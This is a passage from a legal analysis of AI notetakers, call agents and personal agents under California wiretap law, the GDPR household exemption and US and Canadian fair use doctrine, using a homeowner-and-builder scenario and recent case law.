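2. Reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties.
3. Using information obtained in either of these ways.
4. Helping or employing someone to do any of this.

Section 632 forbids recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent. A call is confidential if one of the parties reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 632.7 extends the ban on recording to certain calls on mobile and cordless phones.

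The party exception is a defense under section 631. It doesn't help a party who secretly records a confidential call, because section 632 requires the consent of "all parties". If the builder is in California and nobody has mentioned that the call is being recorded, the homeowner may be liable even if the notetaker does no more than a cassette recorder would.

The provider's own liability depends mostly on section 631, and therefore on whether the provider is an outsider to the call. If it is, the homeowner may also be liable for employing it.

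### Two tests for a vendor's software

California's federal courts have used two main tests, one of which comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom's website used software from FullStory to play back what visitors typed, clicked and scrolled through. FullStory kept the data on its own servers, but nobody alleged that FullStory itself had used the data. The court held that FullStory was an extension of Noom and compared its software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Wu drew on this ruling for the presumption about AI agents that log in for their users.

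The other test is stricter. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023), a judge of the same court considered similar software that had recorded a man filling in a form for an insurance quote. He held that the software company was a third party if it could use the recording for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. He reasoned that Section 631 already bans the use of intercepted information separately, and that this ban would be largely redundant if a plaintiff had to prove use to prove interception. He added that the judges in *Ribas* never asked what the listener intended to do with the conversation. Javier's claim still failed because he had sued too late, though the judge let him amend it, according to Midpage's *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC*.

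In February 2025, the judge in *Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to AI. Google sells businesses Cloud Contact Center AI, which can answer customers with a virtual agent, transcribe their calls and suggest replies to human staff. Several callers sued. Google said that it only supplied a tool. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it also said that it did not train its AI model on the data. The judge let the case proceed, reasoning that Google was a third party because it could use the data to its benefit, "regardless of whether or not it actually did so" (quoted in National Law Review).

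A few judges have gone further and treated any separate company as a third party. Illston found that approach less helpful. It would make nearly every company that stores a recording for someone else a third party.

### One notetaker under two contracts

Suppose the homeowner's notetaker streams the call to its provider, returns a summary and does nothing else. The builder is in California and has not agreed to any of this.

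In the first version of the contract, the provider may use the recordings only for the homeowner's notes, not to train its models. Under *Graham*, as long as the provider complies, it is an extension of the homeowner and has not wiretapped the call. Under the capability test, the contract protects the provider if "capable" means having the right to use the recordings for other purposes, but not if it means having the technical ability, because the provider could still break the contract.

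The courts haven't clearly chosen between those meanings. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a court in Washington state ruled against Amazon partly because nothing showed that its call software was "incapable of using the data for any other purpose". That wording seems to refer to technical ability, but Amazon's terms also gave it the right to use the calls to improve its AI. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a judge who had adopted the capability test at first ruled for Salesforce because the plaintiffs had not shown that it could do anything with their chats except pass them to its client. The plaintiffs succeeded in 2024 after adding details of how Salesforce trained its models on the chats.

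A test based on a provider's legal rights to use the recording makes more sense than a purely technical one. Almost any company that processes sound on its servers could misuse it, so careful and careless providers alike would fail a technical test, and they would lose a good reason to promise restraint. Under a test based on legal rights, a court could still treat a provider that broke its promise as an outsider.

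In the second version, the contract lets the provider train its models on the recordings. The provider fails the capability test under either meaning from the start of the call, even if it never trains on anything. Under *Graham*, it becomes an outsider only if it uses the recordings for itself. The homeowner's agreement to the contract doesn't remove the need for the builder's consent, which section 631 also requires.

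### Calls that an AI answers

In Illston's case, Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. She gave her name, address and credit card number to an AI run by ConverseNow, which handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants. According to Taylor's complaint, nobody told her that another company was on the line. ConverseNow's privacy policy said it used the information to improve its "advertisements, products, and services". Its staff sometimes listened in to help the software with difficult orders.

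In August 2025, Illston denied ConverseNow's request to dismiss the case. She adopted the capability test, but Taylor might also have satisfied *Graham*, since she alleged that ConverseNow actually used callers' conversations to improve its product. ConverseNow also argued that nobody has a confidentiality interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston replied that Taylor's claim was about her personal and financial details, which were enough to make the call confidential at that stage.

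ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call because Taylor had spoken only to its AI. Illston rejected this because Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. The same problem would arise if the homeowner's AI agent phoned the builder for the homeowner. To count as a party, the agent's provider would at least have to make sure the builder knew whose software was speaking.

Even an announcement may not be enough if it is vague. In *Thompson v. SoundHound*, a woman phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She is suing SoundHound, the company behind the restaurant's voice agent, alleging that the message did not tell her that an AI company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, point out that she quotes SoundHound's own privacy policy to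 show that the company was more than an extension of the restaurant. If she wins, the homeowner would have to tell the builder about the provider as well as the recording.

Other judges have disagreed about similar products. Nine days after *Ambriz*, another judge in the Northern District of California dismissed a suit over Talkdesk's call-analysis software, which two clothing retailers used. According to Inside Class Actions, he did not think that recording calls about opening hours and purchases had caused the callers any real harm. But in November 2025, a federal court in San Diego adopted the capability test for Invoca's AI call analysis (Holland & Knight, 2026).

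Federal law can lead to the opposite result even when the software learns from the calls. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), a case about an AI tool that analysed calls to a dental company, an Illinois federal court applied the Wiretap Act's exception for phone services that listen in the ordinary course of their business. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the court found that refining the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. In California, the same refining would suggest that the service provider was an outsider to the call. The federal exception may not cover a separate notetaking app, though, because the tool in *Lisota* was part of the phone service.

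### Meetings that an AI attends

Otter.ai sells a notetaker that joins online meetings as a visible participant. Justin Brewer never had an Otter account, but someone else's Otter notetaker recorded a call he was on. He sued in August 2025, and the court later combined his case with three others. The plaintiffs say that Otter recorded people without their consent and trained its AI on what they said.

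According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Otter argues that it acts only on the instructions of the account holder or meeting host. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Otter was an outsider, because they had plausibly alleged that it kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including building AI models. That allegation would probably have been enough under *Graham* as well.

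According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), the claims under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and an Illinois law on biometric data survived. Judge Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some of the narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. She ruled only that the plaintiffs' account would amount to a violation if proven, and has not decided whether Otter broke the law.

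The federal claim survived, which is surprising because the account holder had consented and federal law requires only one party's consent. The plaintiffs relied on the exception for recordings made with a criminal or tortious purpose, and Lee found that argument plausible, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. The claim may still fail, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), because the Ninth Circuit requires a wrongful purpose separate from the recording itself. The best candidate is training an AI model on the conversation afterwards, but the plaintiffs still have to show that such training is a crime or a tort. If they can, one-party consent would protect far fewer notetakers, even in states that follow the federal rule.

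Otter also passes responsibility to its customers, telling account holders in its terms to "make sure you have the necessary permissions". That may help Otter recover money from a customer, but Brewer never accepted those terms, so they can't count as his consent.

Granola, which faces a similar suit filed on 30 July 2026, transcribes sound live from the user's computer instead of sending a bot into the meeting. The plaintiffs in *Chamberlain v. Granola* quote its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola can warn the others with a chat message and a video watermark, but both are off by default. The company says it does not save the audio, but that would not defeat a claim under section 631, which covers learning the contents of a conversation as well as recording it.

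Granola uses anonymised meeting data from its free and business plans to improve its models unless the user turns this off. A person on the other end of the call can't turn it off because they have no account. Granola acknowledges that it cannot extract data from a model once training is complete.

### Whether the notetaker is a tape recorder

Providers compare a notetaker to the recorder in *Rogers* because the user decides when to turn it on and gets the notes. They argue that a recorder's manufacturer doesn't become an eavesdropper when a customer records a conversation. They can add that people now routinely store recordings on someone else's server, so a test that depends on what the server's owner might do with a recording would penalize them for using modern equipment.

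The plaintiffs reply that a tape recorder doesn't send the call to a company that can learn from it. This reply is strong against a provider that trains on calls but weaker against one that has promised not to, because the builder's words are then used only for the homeowner's notes, as they would be on a tape. The plaintiffs might still object that the words go to someone outside the conversation while it is going on, which troubled the court in *Ribas*. The listener in that case doesn't seem to have needed a commercial motive to be liable.

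The *Graham* test closely resembles a legal agent's duty not to use the principal's information for its own ends. But that duty protects the principal, who may waive it. The homeowner, as principal, could let a provider train on the call in exchange for a free account, even though some of the harm would fall on the builder. Morgan had no right to make that choice about V2X's documents, and it is hard to see why the homeowner should have that right over the builder's half of a conversation.

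Section 631 also protects the builder imperfectly from having their words used for training, because it covers only messages in transit. Mayer Brown (2025) describes *Torres v. Prudential*, in which a court rejected a claim because the outside company accessed the plaintiffs' messages only after transmission. If the homeowner recorded the call on their own device and uploaded the file that evening, the provider could make the same argument, even though it would receive the same words and could train the same model. The homeowner would still need the builder's consent under section 632 to record the call.

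### What the appeals courts and the legislature have left open

The Ninth Circuit has twice ruled without choosing between the tests. In an earlier appeal in *Javier*, in 2022, it expressly left open whether the software company was a third party. In July 2025, it decided *Gutierrez v. Converse* on the evidence. A shopper had used the chat feature on Converse's website, which Salesforce helped to run. She lost because her evidence showed at most that Salesforce could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit. The ruling is not binding precedent, and it concerns a different element of section 631 from the capability test, which only determines who counts as an outsider. Still, it suggests that plaintiffs who show only a capability may survive a motion to dismiss and later lose the case. Plaintiffs suing a notetaker may find it easier to prove that their words were read in transit,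 because the product has to process the words to transcribe them.

The Ninth Circuit has confirmed the party exception. In *Thomas v. Papa John's* (2025), a customer sued the pizza chain for monitoring visits to its website. Crowell & Moring reported that the court held only outsiders liable for eavesdropping, so Papa John's could not be liable for eavesdropping on its own communications.

Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Popa v. Microsoft*, about software that replays visits to websites, undermines claims based only on what a company could do with the data. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet on this ground, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had actually accessed. They have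 since amended their complaint. Lee, however, found that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations was an injury in itself, so plaintiffs can still use the theory against notetakers. California's state courts can be less strict about injury, which Bleicher and Landis think is why Thompson sued SoundHound there.

California's legislature considered a much broader answer in Senate Bill 690. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from private suits under sections 631, 632 and 632.7, according to Fenwick. Many notetaker providers could have relied on that exemption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) objected that such an exemption was too blunt and might shield genuine privacy violations.

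The version that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 deals with a different kind of claim, in which website visitors compare ordinary tracking software to a pen register, a device that logs the numbers a telephone dials. Visitors had brought thousands of these suits, but now only the state's Attorney General may bring such claims against private companies over websites and apps. People can still sue under the rest of CIPA for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026). The builder can therefore still sue if the homeowner's notetaker listens without permission.

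## Handling other people's data for a private user: the GDPR household exemption

Section 631 protects the builder's words only while they are in transit, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects them for as long as anyone keeps them, because it covers nearly anything a computer does with information about an identifiable person. Anyone subject to the GDPR needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using such information. They must usually also tell the people concerned that they are using it, and give those people a copy on request.

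These rules would be absurd for a family's Christmas card list, so the regulation's opening chapter, *CHAPTER I General provisions*, excludes what a natural person does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). Only human beings can use this household exemption. An AI provider is a company, so it would have to rely on its user's exemption.

Recital 18 makes that very difficult. Recitals are explanatory notes at the front of an EU regulation that guide courts' reading of it but don't bind them. *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, on gdpr-info.eu, lists correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples of private activities, but adds that the GDPR applies to controllers or processors that "provide the means" for them. In the language of the old Restatements of Agency, the exemption is an immunity personal to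 the principal.

### Controllers and processors

The European Commission describes a controller as whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Companies that decide this together are joint controllers and must agree on who does what. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for an employer.

Most duties fall on the controller, including finding a legal basis and answering people's requests about their data. A processor must keep the data secure and follow the controller's instructions. If the processor starts to decide the purposes itself, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use. A provider's actual role matters more than its label in the contract. Sweden's data protection authority looks at an AI provider's actual influence over the processing, according to GDPR Register's *AI providers under GDPR*.

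### Lindqvist and Ryneš

The EU's Court of Justice set the main limits of the exemption under an older directive with the same wording.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who taught catechism in a Swedish parish, made web pages on her home computer for people preparing for confirmation. She described herself and 18 colleagues, with their jobs, hobbies and in some cases phone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. She took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them, but a Swedish court still fined her.

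In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only activities within people's private or family life. Publishing personal data on the internet clearly falls outside it, the Court said, because an indefinite number of people can then see the data. Lindqvist's good intentions and lack of profit did not change this. The Court also classed her remark about a colleague's foot injury as health data, which the law protects more strictly.

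František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic because unknown attackers kept breaking the windows. It filmed his entrance, but also the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. After someone broke another window with a catapult, the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them challenged the recording, and the Czech data protection authority found that Ryneš had broken the law.

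In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court read the exemption narrowly because the directive protected a fundamental right and exempted only "purely" personal or household activity. The exemption didn't apply to Ryneš's camera because a camera that covers even part of a public space is "directed outwards" from the private setting. But the Court added that he could rely on a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property, so a person who loses the exemption has to follow the data protection rules, but those rules may still allow the activity.

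### An AI agent that plans a party

Suppose the homeowner lives in Ireland and is planning their mother's seventieth birthday party. They ask an AI agent to read their inbox, build a file on the friends and relatives who might come, and post an invitation. The model runs on the provider's servers.

The GDPR household exemption covers the homeowner while the agent reads the inbox. Other people wrote most of the emails, but the same is true of letters a person keeps at home.

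The provider is not exempt, but its role is harder to determine. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats a company that supplies an agent as a service as a processor. However, it covers agents used by organisations, which have a controller's duties that the homeowner does not. IAPP's *Data subjects as controllers* explains that private users of a chatbot can fit the definition of a controller, but that the exemption often frees them from answering other people's requests about what they typed. If the provider is only a processor, the homeowner's aunt can't require anyone to tell her what the agent has read about her.

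Calling the provider a controller would close that gap. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has long said that only a controller may decide things like which data to use and how long to keep it, and a consumer provider often sets the retention period itself. But a controller would need its own legal basis for reading every email, including any that mention an uncle's operation. The GDPR generally forbids the use of health data, and a company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Applied strictly, this rule could make it illegal for the provider to read an ordinary family inbox. It is more workable to treat the provider as a processor while it does only what the homeowner asked.

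The file records who is vegetarian, who is divorced and who no longer speaks to whom. The exemption can cover a file this detailed because it depends on the activity, not the amount of detail. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, it applies to data that an individual keeps for family or household affairs, unless they publish it or use it commercially. The homeowner would lose the exemption if they used the file to sell insurance to the guests.

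If the agent also looks up the guests online, it reaches outside the home, as the camera did in *Ryneš*. The comparison is weak for an occasional search, since Recital 18 mentions online activity and people often look up their cousins. It is stronger for an agent that continuously monitors the cousins' public accounts.

Saving the file in the agent's memory doesn't by itself make the provider a controller, because the AEPD regards a service as a processor when it stores a user's context in order to function. But if the provider used the file to choose advertisements, it would be using the data for its own purpose.

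Emailing the invitation to thirty guests is still correspondence. If the agent posts it on a public web page with the mother's age, her address and the guest list, the homeowner has done much the same as Lindqvist and becomes a controller. The provider remains a processor if it only carried out the instruction.

The hardest case is an agent that chooses the public setting by itself when the homeowner only wanted to tell the family. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an agent's autonomy doesn't remove human responsibility for the processing. Neither the homeowner nor the provider can therefore blame the software, but they could still blame each other. If the homeowner asked for a private invitation, the provider looks more responsible, since a processor's duty of security includes preventing unauthorised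 disclosure. The homeowner would be in a weaker position after telling the agent only to "post an invitation".

The provider's duty of security also matters because of prompt injection. The AEPD warns against an agent that reads unvetted emails, has access to sensitive information and acts without supervision, and the party agent does all three.

### Training on the inbox

The provider becomes a controller if it trains its models on the emails for its own benefit. The AEPD gives retraining as an example of a purpose unrelated to the original controller. France's CNIL similarly says in *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers* that a company that selects training data on its own account may be a controller.

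The homeowner can no more consent for the aunt than for the builder, so the provider would probably rely on its legitimate interests instead. EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out three conditions for that legal basis:

1. The company or a third party pursues a legitimate interest.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
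3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

The draft is about data from public websites. A provider would find the third condition much harder to meet with private emails, because the aunt wrote to the homeowner and had no reason to expect a company to learn from her words.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission appears to agree. According to its 4 December statement, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), it supervises several global technology companies for the whole EU and had been discussing agents and training with them. KBY Technologies' *DPC* (2026) reports that the authority considers training on private messages read by agents incompatible with the GDPR, and that several large companies have promised not to do it. The authority didn't name the companies or say whether their promises are binding.

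The homeowner could conceivably share the provider's liability. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it on. Someone who connects a family inbox to an agent that trains on it does something similar. De Conca (2020) considered this risk for owners of smart speakers, whose guests' voices may reach Amazon or Google, and argued for generally exempting them because they have so little power compared with those companies. Her argument fits the homeowner well. A shop, by contrast, can negotiate or leave out the button, and it earns money from its visitors.

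### An agent on the homeowner's own computer

If the whole agent runs on the homeowner's computer, the provider receives no data and is neither a controller nor a processor. Although it has provided the means of processing the data, Recital 18 refers only to controllers and processors that do so. The AEPD likewise sees no need to analyse anyone else's responsibility when an agent runs entirely locally.

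The homeowner is still exempt for the inbox and the file, but loses the exemption by publishing the invitation. The aunt has no more rights over the file than she would have over a paper notebook, but no company has a copy. As with Codex, the homeowner would have to check that the agent doesn't send parts of the file to outside services.

### What regulators have left open

Regulators have written mainly for organisations. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guidance but acknowledges that such use may also raise legal questions. The ICO's chapter discusses personal assistants and the information they may gather about people the user deals with, but it doesn't mention the household exemption. The ICO doubts that ordinary users have the skills to govern an agent, and expects suppliers to provide suitable safeguards. It lists the difficulty of assigning controller and processor roles as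 one of the new risks of agents (ICO). It describes the whole report as early thinking, not guidance, so the report doesn't settle which role the party agent's provider has.

More rules may be on the way. The EDPB plans guidelines on generative AI, according to law.co.il's *EDPB Adopts 2026–2027 Work Program* (2026). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted privacy guidelines that address agents and chatbot memory. It planned to adopt them in November 2026, according to Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026).

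The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main dispute over definitions has been about what counts as "personal data". Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. The party agent's provider could have tried to qualify by replacing the relatives' names with codes and deleting the key. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected it in their negotiating position of October 2026.

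The same position also includes a new article that would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, as *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. Providers already use that legal basis, but lawyers dispute whether they may. Because the article covers operating an AI as well as training it, a provider that counts as a controller would have a firmer basis for reading the homeowner's inbox, although the aunt's interests would still weigh against it. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

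### Extending the exemption to the provider

A provider can argue that the exemption is little use if it doesn't cover the tools people need. The homeowner may lawfully make the file by hand, and the aunt is hardly worse off if software makes the same file for the same party. Some of a controller's duties could even reduce privacy. To answer the aunt's request for a copy, the provider would have to search the homeowner's private files and perhaps show her what the homeowner wrote about her. The GDPR limits the right to a copy where it would harm others, but someone at the provider would still have to look through the files.

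However, if the homeowner hired a party planner, nobody would expect the planning company to be exempt. The exemption exists because regulating private life is intrusive and one person can do only limited harm with an address book. Neither reason applies to a company with millions of inboxes. The aunt may appear in the inboxes of twenty relatives who use the same provider. Each relative knows only part of her life, but the provider could combine the parts, and a single breach could expose them all. If the provider trains a model on the emails, outsiders may also be able to extract her details from it, a risk the ICO raises.

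These are good reasons to keep the provider within the GDPR, but they don't require it to have every duty of a controller while it carries out the homeowner's task. As a processor, it would have to secure the data and use it only as instructed, and the homeowner's notes would stay private. But the homeowner gives those instructions, and could accept terms that permit much wider use. A legislature could fix this by forbidding providers to use third parties' data from a private user's account for anything except the user's task, whatever the user has agreed to.

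## Copying a work for a customer: from copy shops to AI agents

Under American copyright law, whether someone may copy a work without the owner's consent can depend on what the copy is for. The homeowner, a subscriber, asked the AI agent to summarise a paywalled newspaper article about the builder. To do this, the agent has to copy the article, leaving at least one copy on the provider's servers. The homeowner wants to know how the builder treated other customers, while the provider wants to sell AI subscriptions. Courts are much more sympathetic to the homeowner's purpose than to the provider's.

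### The four factors

The broadest American exception to copyright is fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives examples, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and tells courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the work. Copying a news report is easier to justify than copying a novel.
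3. How much the copier took, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a different purpose from the original instead of replacing it. Under the fourth, they ask what would happen to the market for the original if many people did the same thing. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so the newspaper owns the reporter's sentences but not the news that the builder has lost three lawsuits.

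Section 107 refers to "the use" without specifying whose. This causes no trouble when a student photocopies a chapter to study it. But if a shop photocopies it for her, "the use" could mean her studying or the shop's sale of copies.

### A copy shop and a law library

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, had to choose between those two purposes in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996). Professors at the University of Michigan picked extracts from books, and a copy shop in Ann Arbor bound them into coursepacks and sold them to students. Other shops paid the publishers for permission, but this shop's owner believed he didn't have to. Three publishers sued over six extracts, which ranged from 5 to 30 percent of the original books.

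The shop argued that the students could lawfully have copied the pages themselves, so they could pay someone else to do it. The majority doubted that the students' own copying would have been lawful, but said it made no difference, because the publishers were challenging the shop's copying rather than the students' noncommercial use. The shop copied for sale and got an advantage over its competitors by not paying the publishers. The majority also found harm to the market, because publishers already earned money by licensing extracts and would lose it if every shop did the same.

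The dissenting judges replied that the shop sold a copying service at a per-page price that did not depend on the content, and that section 107 expressly mentions "multiple copies for classroom use". The argument about lost fees also looks circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the shop owed one. That is less of a problem when competing shops already pay the fees, as they did in Ann Arbor.

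Canada's Supreme Court took a different approach in *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Staff at the Law Society's library in Toronto photocopied cases, articles and book extracts for lawyers at their request, and three legal publishers sued. Fair dealing, Canada's counterpart to fair use, covers only listed purposes, including research. The librarians weren't researching anything themselves, but the Court held that finding and copying the material was a necessary part of the lawyers' research, even when the lawyers were working for paying clients.

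The library made single copies for approved purposes, had staff review requests for large portions of a book, and charged only enough to cover its costs. The Court let the library rely on this policy, so it didn't have to prove how each lawyer used each copy.

Eight years later the same court extended this reasoning to commercial companies. In *SOCAN v. Bell Canada* (2012), online music shops let customers hear short previews of songs. The Court considered the previews from the customers' perspective and held that choosing what to buy was research. In *Alberta (Education) v. Access Copyright*, decided the same day, it added that a copier can't present its own separate purpose as the user's.

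In the terms of section 345 of the old Restatements of Agency, Canadian law lets a researcher have someone else do the copying, as long as the helper has no purpose of its own. The Sixth Circuit treated fair use as closer to a permission that belongs only to the customer, at least when the helper copies for profit.

### Who makes the copy

In Ann Arbor and Toronto, employees ran the machines, so it was clear who made the copies. With an automated service, a court first has to decide whether the company or its customer made the copy. The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision* after the cable company that television networks and film studios sued.

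Cablevision had designed a video recorder that would run on its own premises instead of in the customer's home. When a customer chose a programme with the remote control, a computer would record a separate copy for that customer on a hard disk. The Second Circuit held that the customer made the recording. The judges saw a significant difference between asking an employee to operate a copying machine and giving a command to a system that executes it automatically. They thought Cablevision was more like a shop owner who lets customers use a photocopier.

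The court didn't consider anyone's purpose, because Cablevision had agreed not to argue fair use. In return, the networks and studios had agreed not to argue that Cablevision was liable for helping its customers infringe. *Cablevision* therefore concerns who copies, while *Michigan Document Services* and *CCH* concern whose purpose counts once a court has found that the helper copied. An AI provider would rather persuade a court that its user did the copying, because the provider's own commercial purpose then hardly matters. If the court finds that the provider copied, the provider can still argue, as the library did in *CCH*, that it copied for its user's purpose.

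Two later cases weaken the first argument. Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and sent broadcast television to them over the internet. Its system did nothing until the subscriber clicked, but in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) the Supreme Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, because it closely resembled the cable companies Congress had meant to regulate. That case concerned public performance, not copying. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered whether the property website Zillow had controlled the copying, started it or selected the material. Zillow was not directly liable for most of the photographs others had supplied for property listings, but it was liable for those its staff had chosen for a searchable collection of home designs.

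### An AI agent that reads the newspaper

If the homeowner's AI agent works like Perplexity's Comet, the homeowner's own browser loads the article, which the subscription allows. The agent's provider also receives a copy of the page, which it may keep with the saved conversation. The summary can be another copy if it closely follows the article's wording.

The homeowner named the article and gave a command to an automatic system. Under *Cablevision*, that makes the homeowner the copier, and the Ninth Circuit's view that Comet's Assistant is the user's tool supports this conclusion. A court would then ask whether one subscriber may copy one news report for a private dispute. The newspaper would probably lose, because the software copied the whole article only to produce a few notes and the newspaper has already received its subscription fee.

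The provider is in a weaker position if the homeowner asks only for "anything about this builder". The software then searches, picks six articles and copies them all, whereas a video recorder doesn't choose programmes. Selection counted against Zillow, although Zillow's employees did the selecting and here a program does it in response to the homeowner's request. A court could hold the provider responsible without treating the program as a person, by finding that the provider's system did much more than follow instructions.

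If a court does find that the provider copied the article, the provider couldn't rely on the homeowner's private purpose under *Michigan Document Services*. But the copy shop in that case sold students exact copies of pages, while the summary gives the homeowner the article's facts in other words. That difference helps the provider on the first and third fair use factors.

The fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work, is harder to satisfy because rights holders now sell licenses to AI companies. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 such deals by April 2026. In one, Perplexity licensed articles from more than 200 of Gannett's local newspapers for use in Comet. As in Ann Arbor, some companies pay for permission while others copy without paying. However, many of the deals concern training, and a fee for training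 a model doesn't establish that publishers can charge each time a subscriber's software reads an article.

In Canada, the provider could argue that it was helping with the homeowner's research. That argument would be much weaker if the provider also trained a model on the article or stored the article to answer other people's questions, because those would be separate purposes.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence

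On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a company that had copied text to train an AI. ROSS sold a search engine for court opinions. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a lawyer could type in a question and receive relevant passages from about ten million opinions, which are free for anyone to copy.

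To get training examples for the software, ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded as answers, from great to irrelevant. LegalEase and its subcontractor based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them.

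ROSS pointed out that its customers never saw the headnotes. The court accepted that training was "arguably" a slightly different use, but looked at what the training was for. As Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court found ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find the law. The court distinguished the Google Books litigation because Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw.

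The other factors weren't enough for ROSS to win. The headnotes were largely factual, which helped it a little. ROSS had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court regarded each one as a complete work. The court also thought that ROSS didn't need to copy any of them, since it could have written its questions from the free opinions. ROSS had also advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

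The same court had been more generous to the copier in April, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. A website had republished privately written building standards that governments had adopted as law. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court thought this was likely fair use, even though the copying was word for word, because the website's purpose was to tell people what the law is. The standards body had also failed to prove that the website was taking its market.

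The *ROSS* reasoning is a problem for an AI agent that summarises news. If a court looks past the technical steps to the final purpose, it would see that the agent informs readers about events, as the newspaper does. But necessity is a stronger argument for the agent than it was for ROSS, because the agent can't summarise an article without reading it.

ROSS didn't dispute on appeal that copying by LegalEase and its subcontractor counted as its own, so the customer who ordered the copies was liable for them. According to Brinsa, ROSS had also tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in ROSS, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court said that this counted against ROSS to the extent that good faith still matters in fair use. An AI agent's use of its own user's subscription to read an article at that user's request is much easier to defend as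 good faith.

The opinion leaves generative AI, which writes new text, for another case. Montgomery-Reeves notes that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI" because it only returned existing passages. Lawyers nevertheless expect parties to test the opinion's reasoning in the pending AI suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes that view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use. ROSS's facts were unusually bad for a defendant, though, since few AI companies train on a rival's editorial work to sell the same service to the same customers.

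### The suits over retrieval and summaries

The cases closest to the homeowner's errand concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to an AI model to use in its answer. According to Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, the publishers in the main suits allege that the AI company copies their articles when it collects them, that its answers reproduce substantial parts of the articles, and that people then don't visit the publishers' sites.

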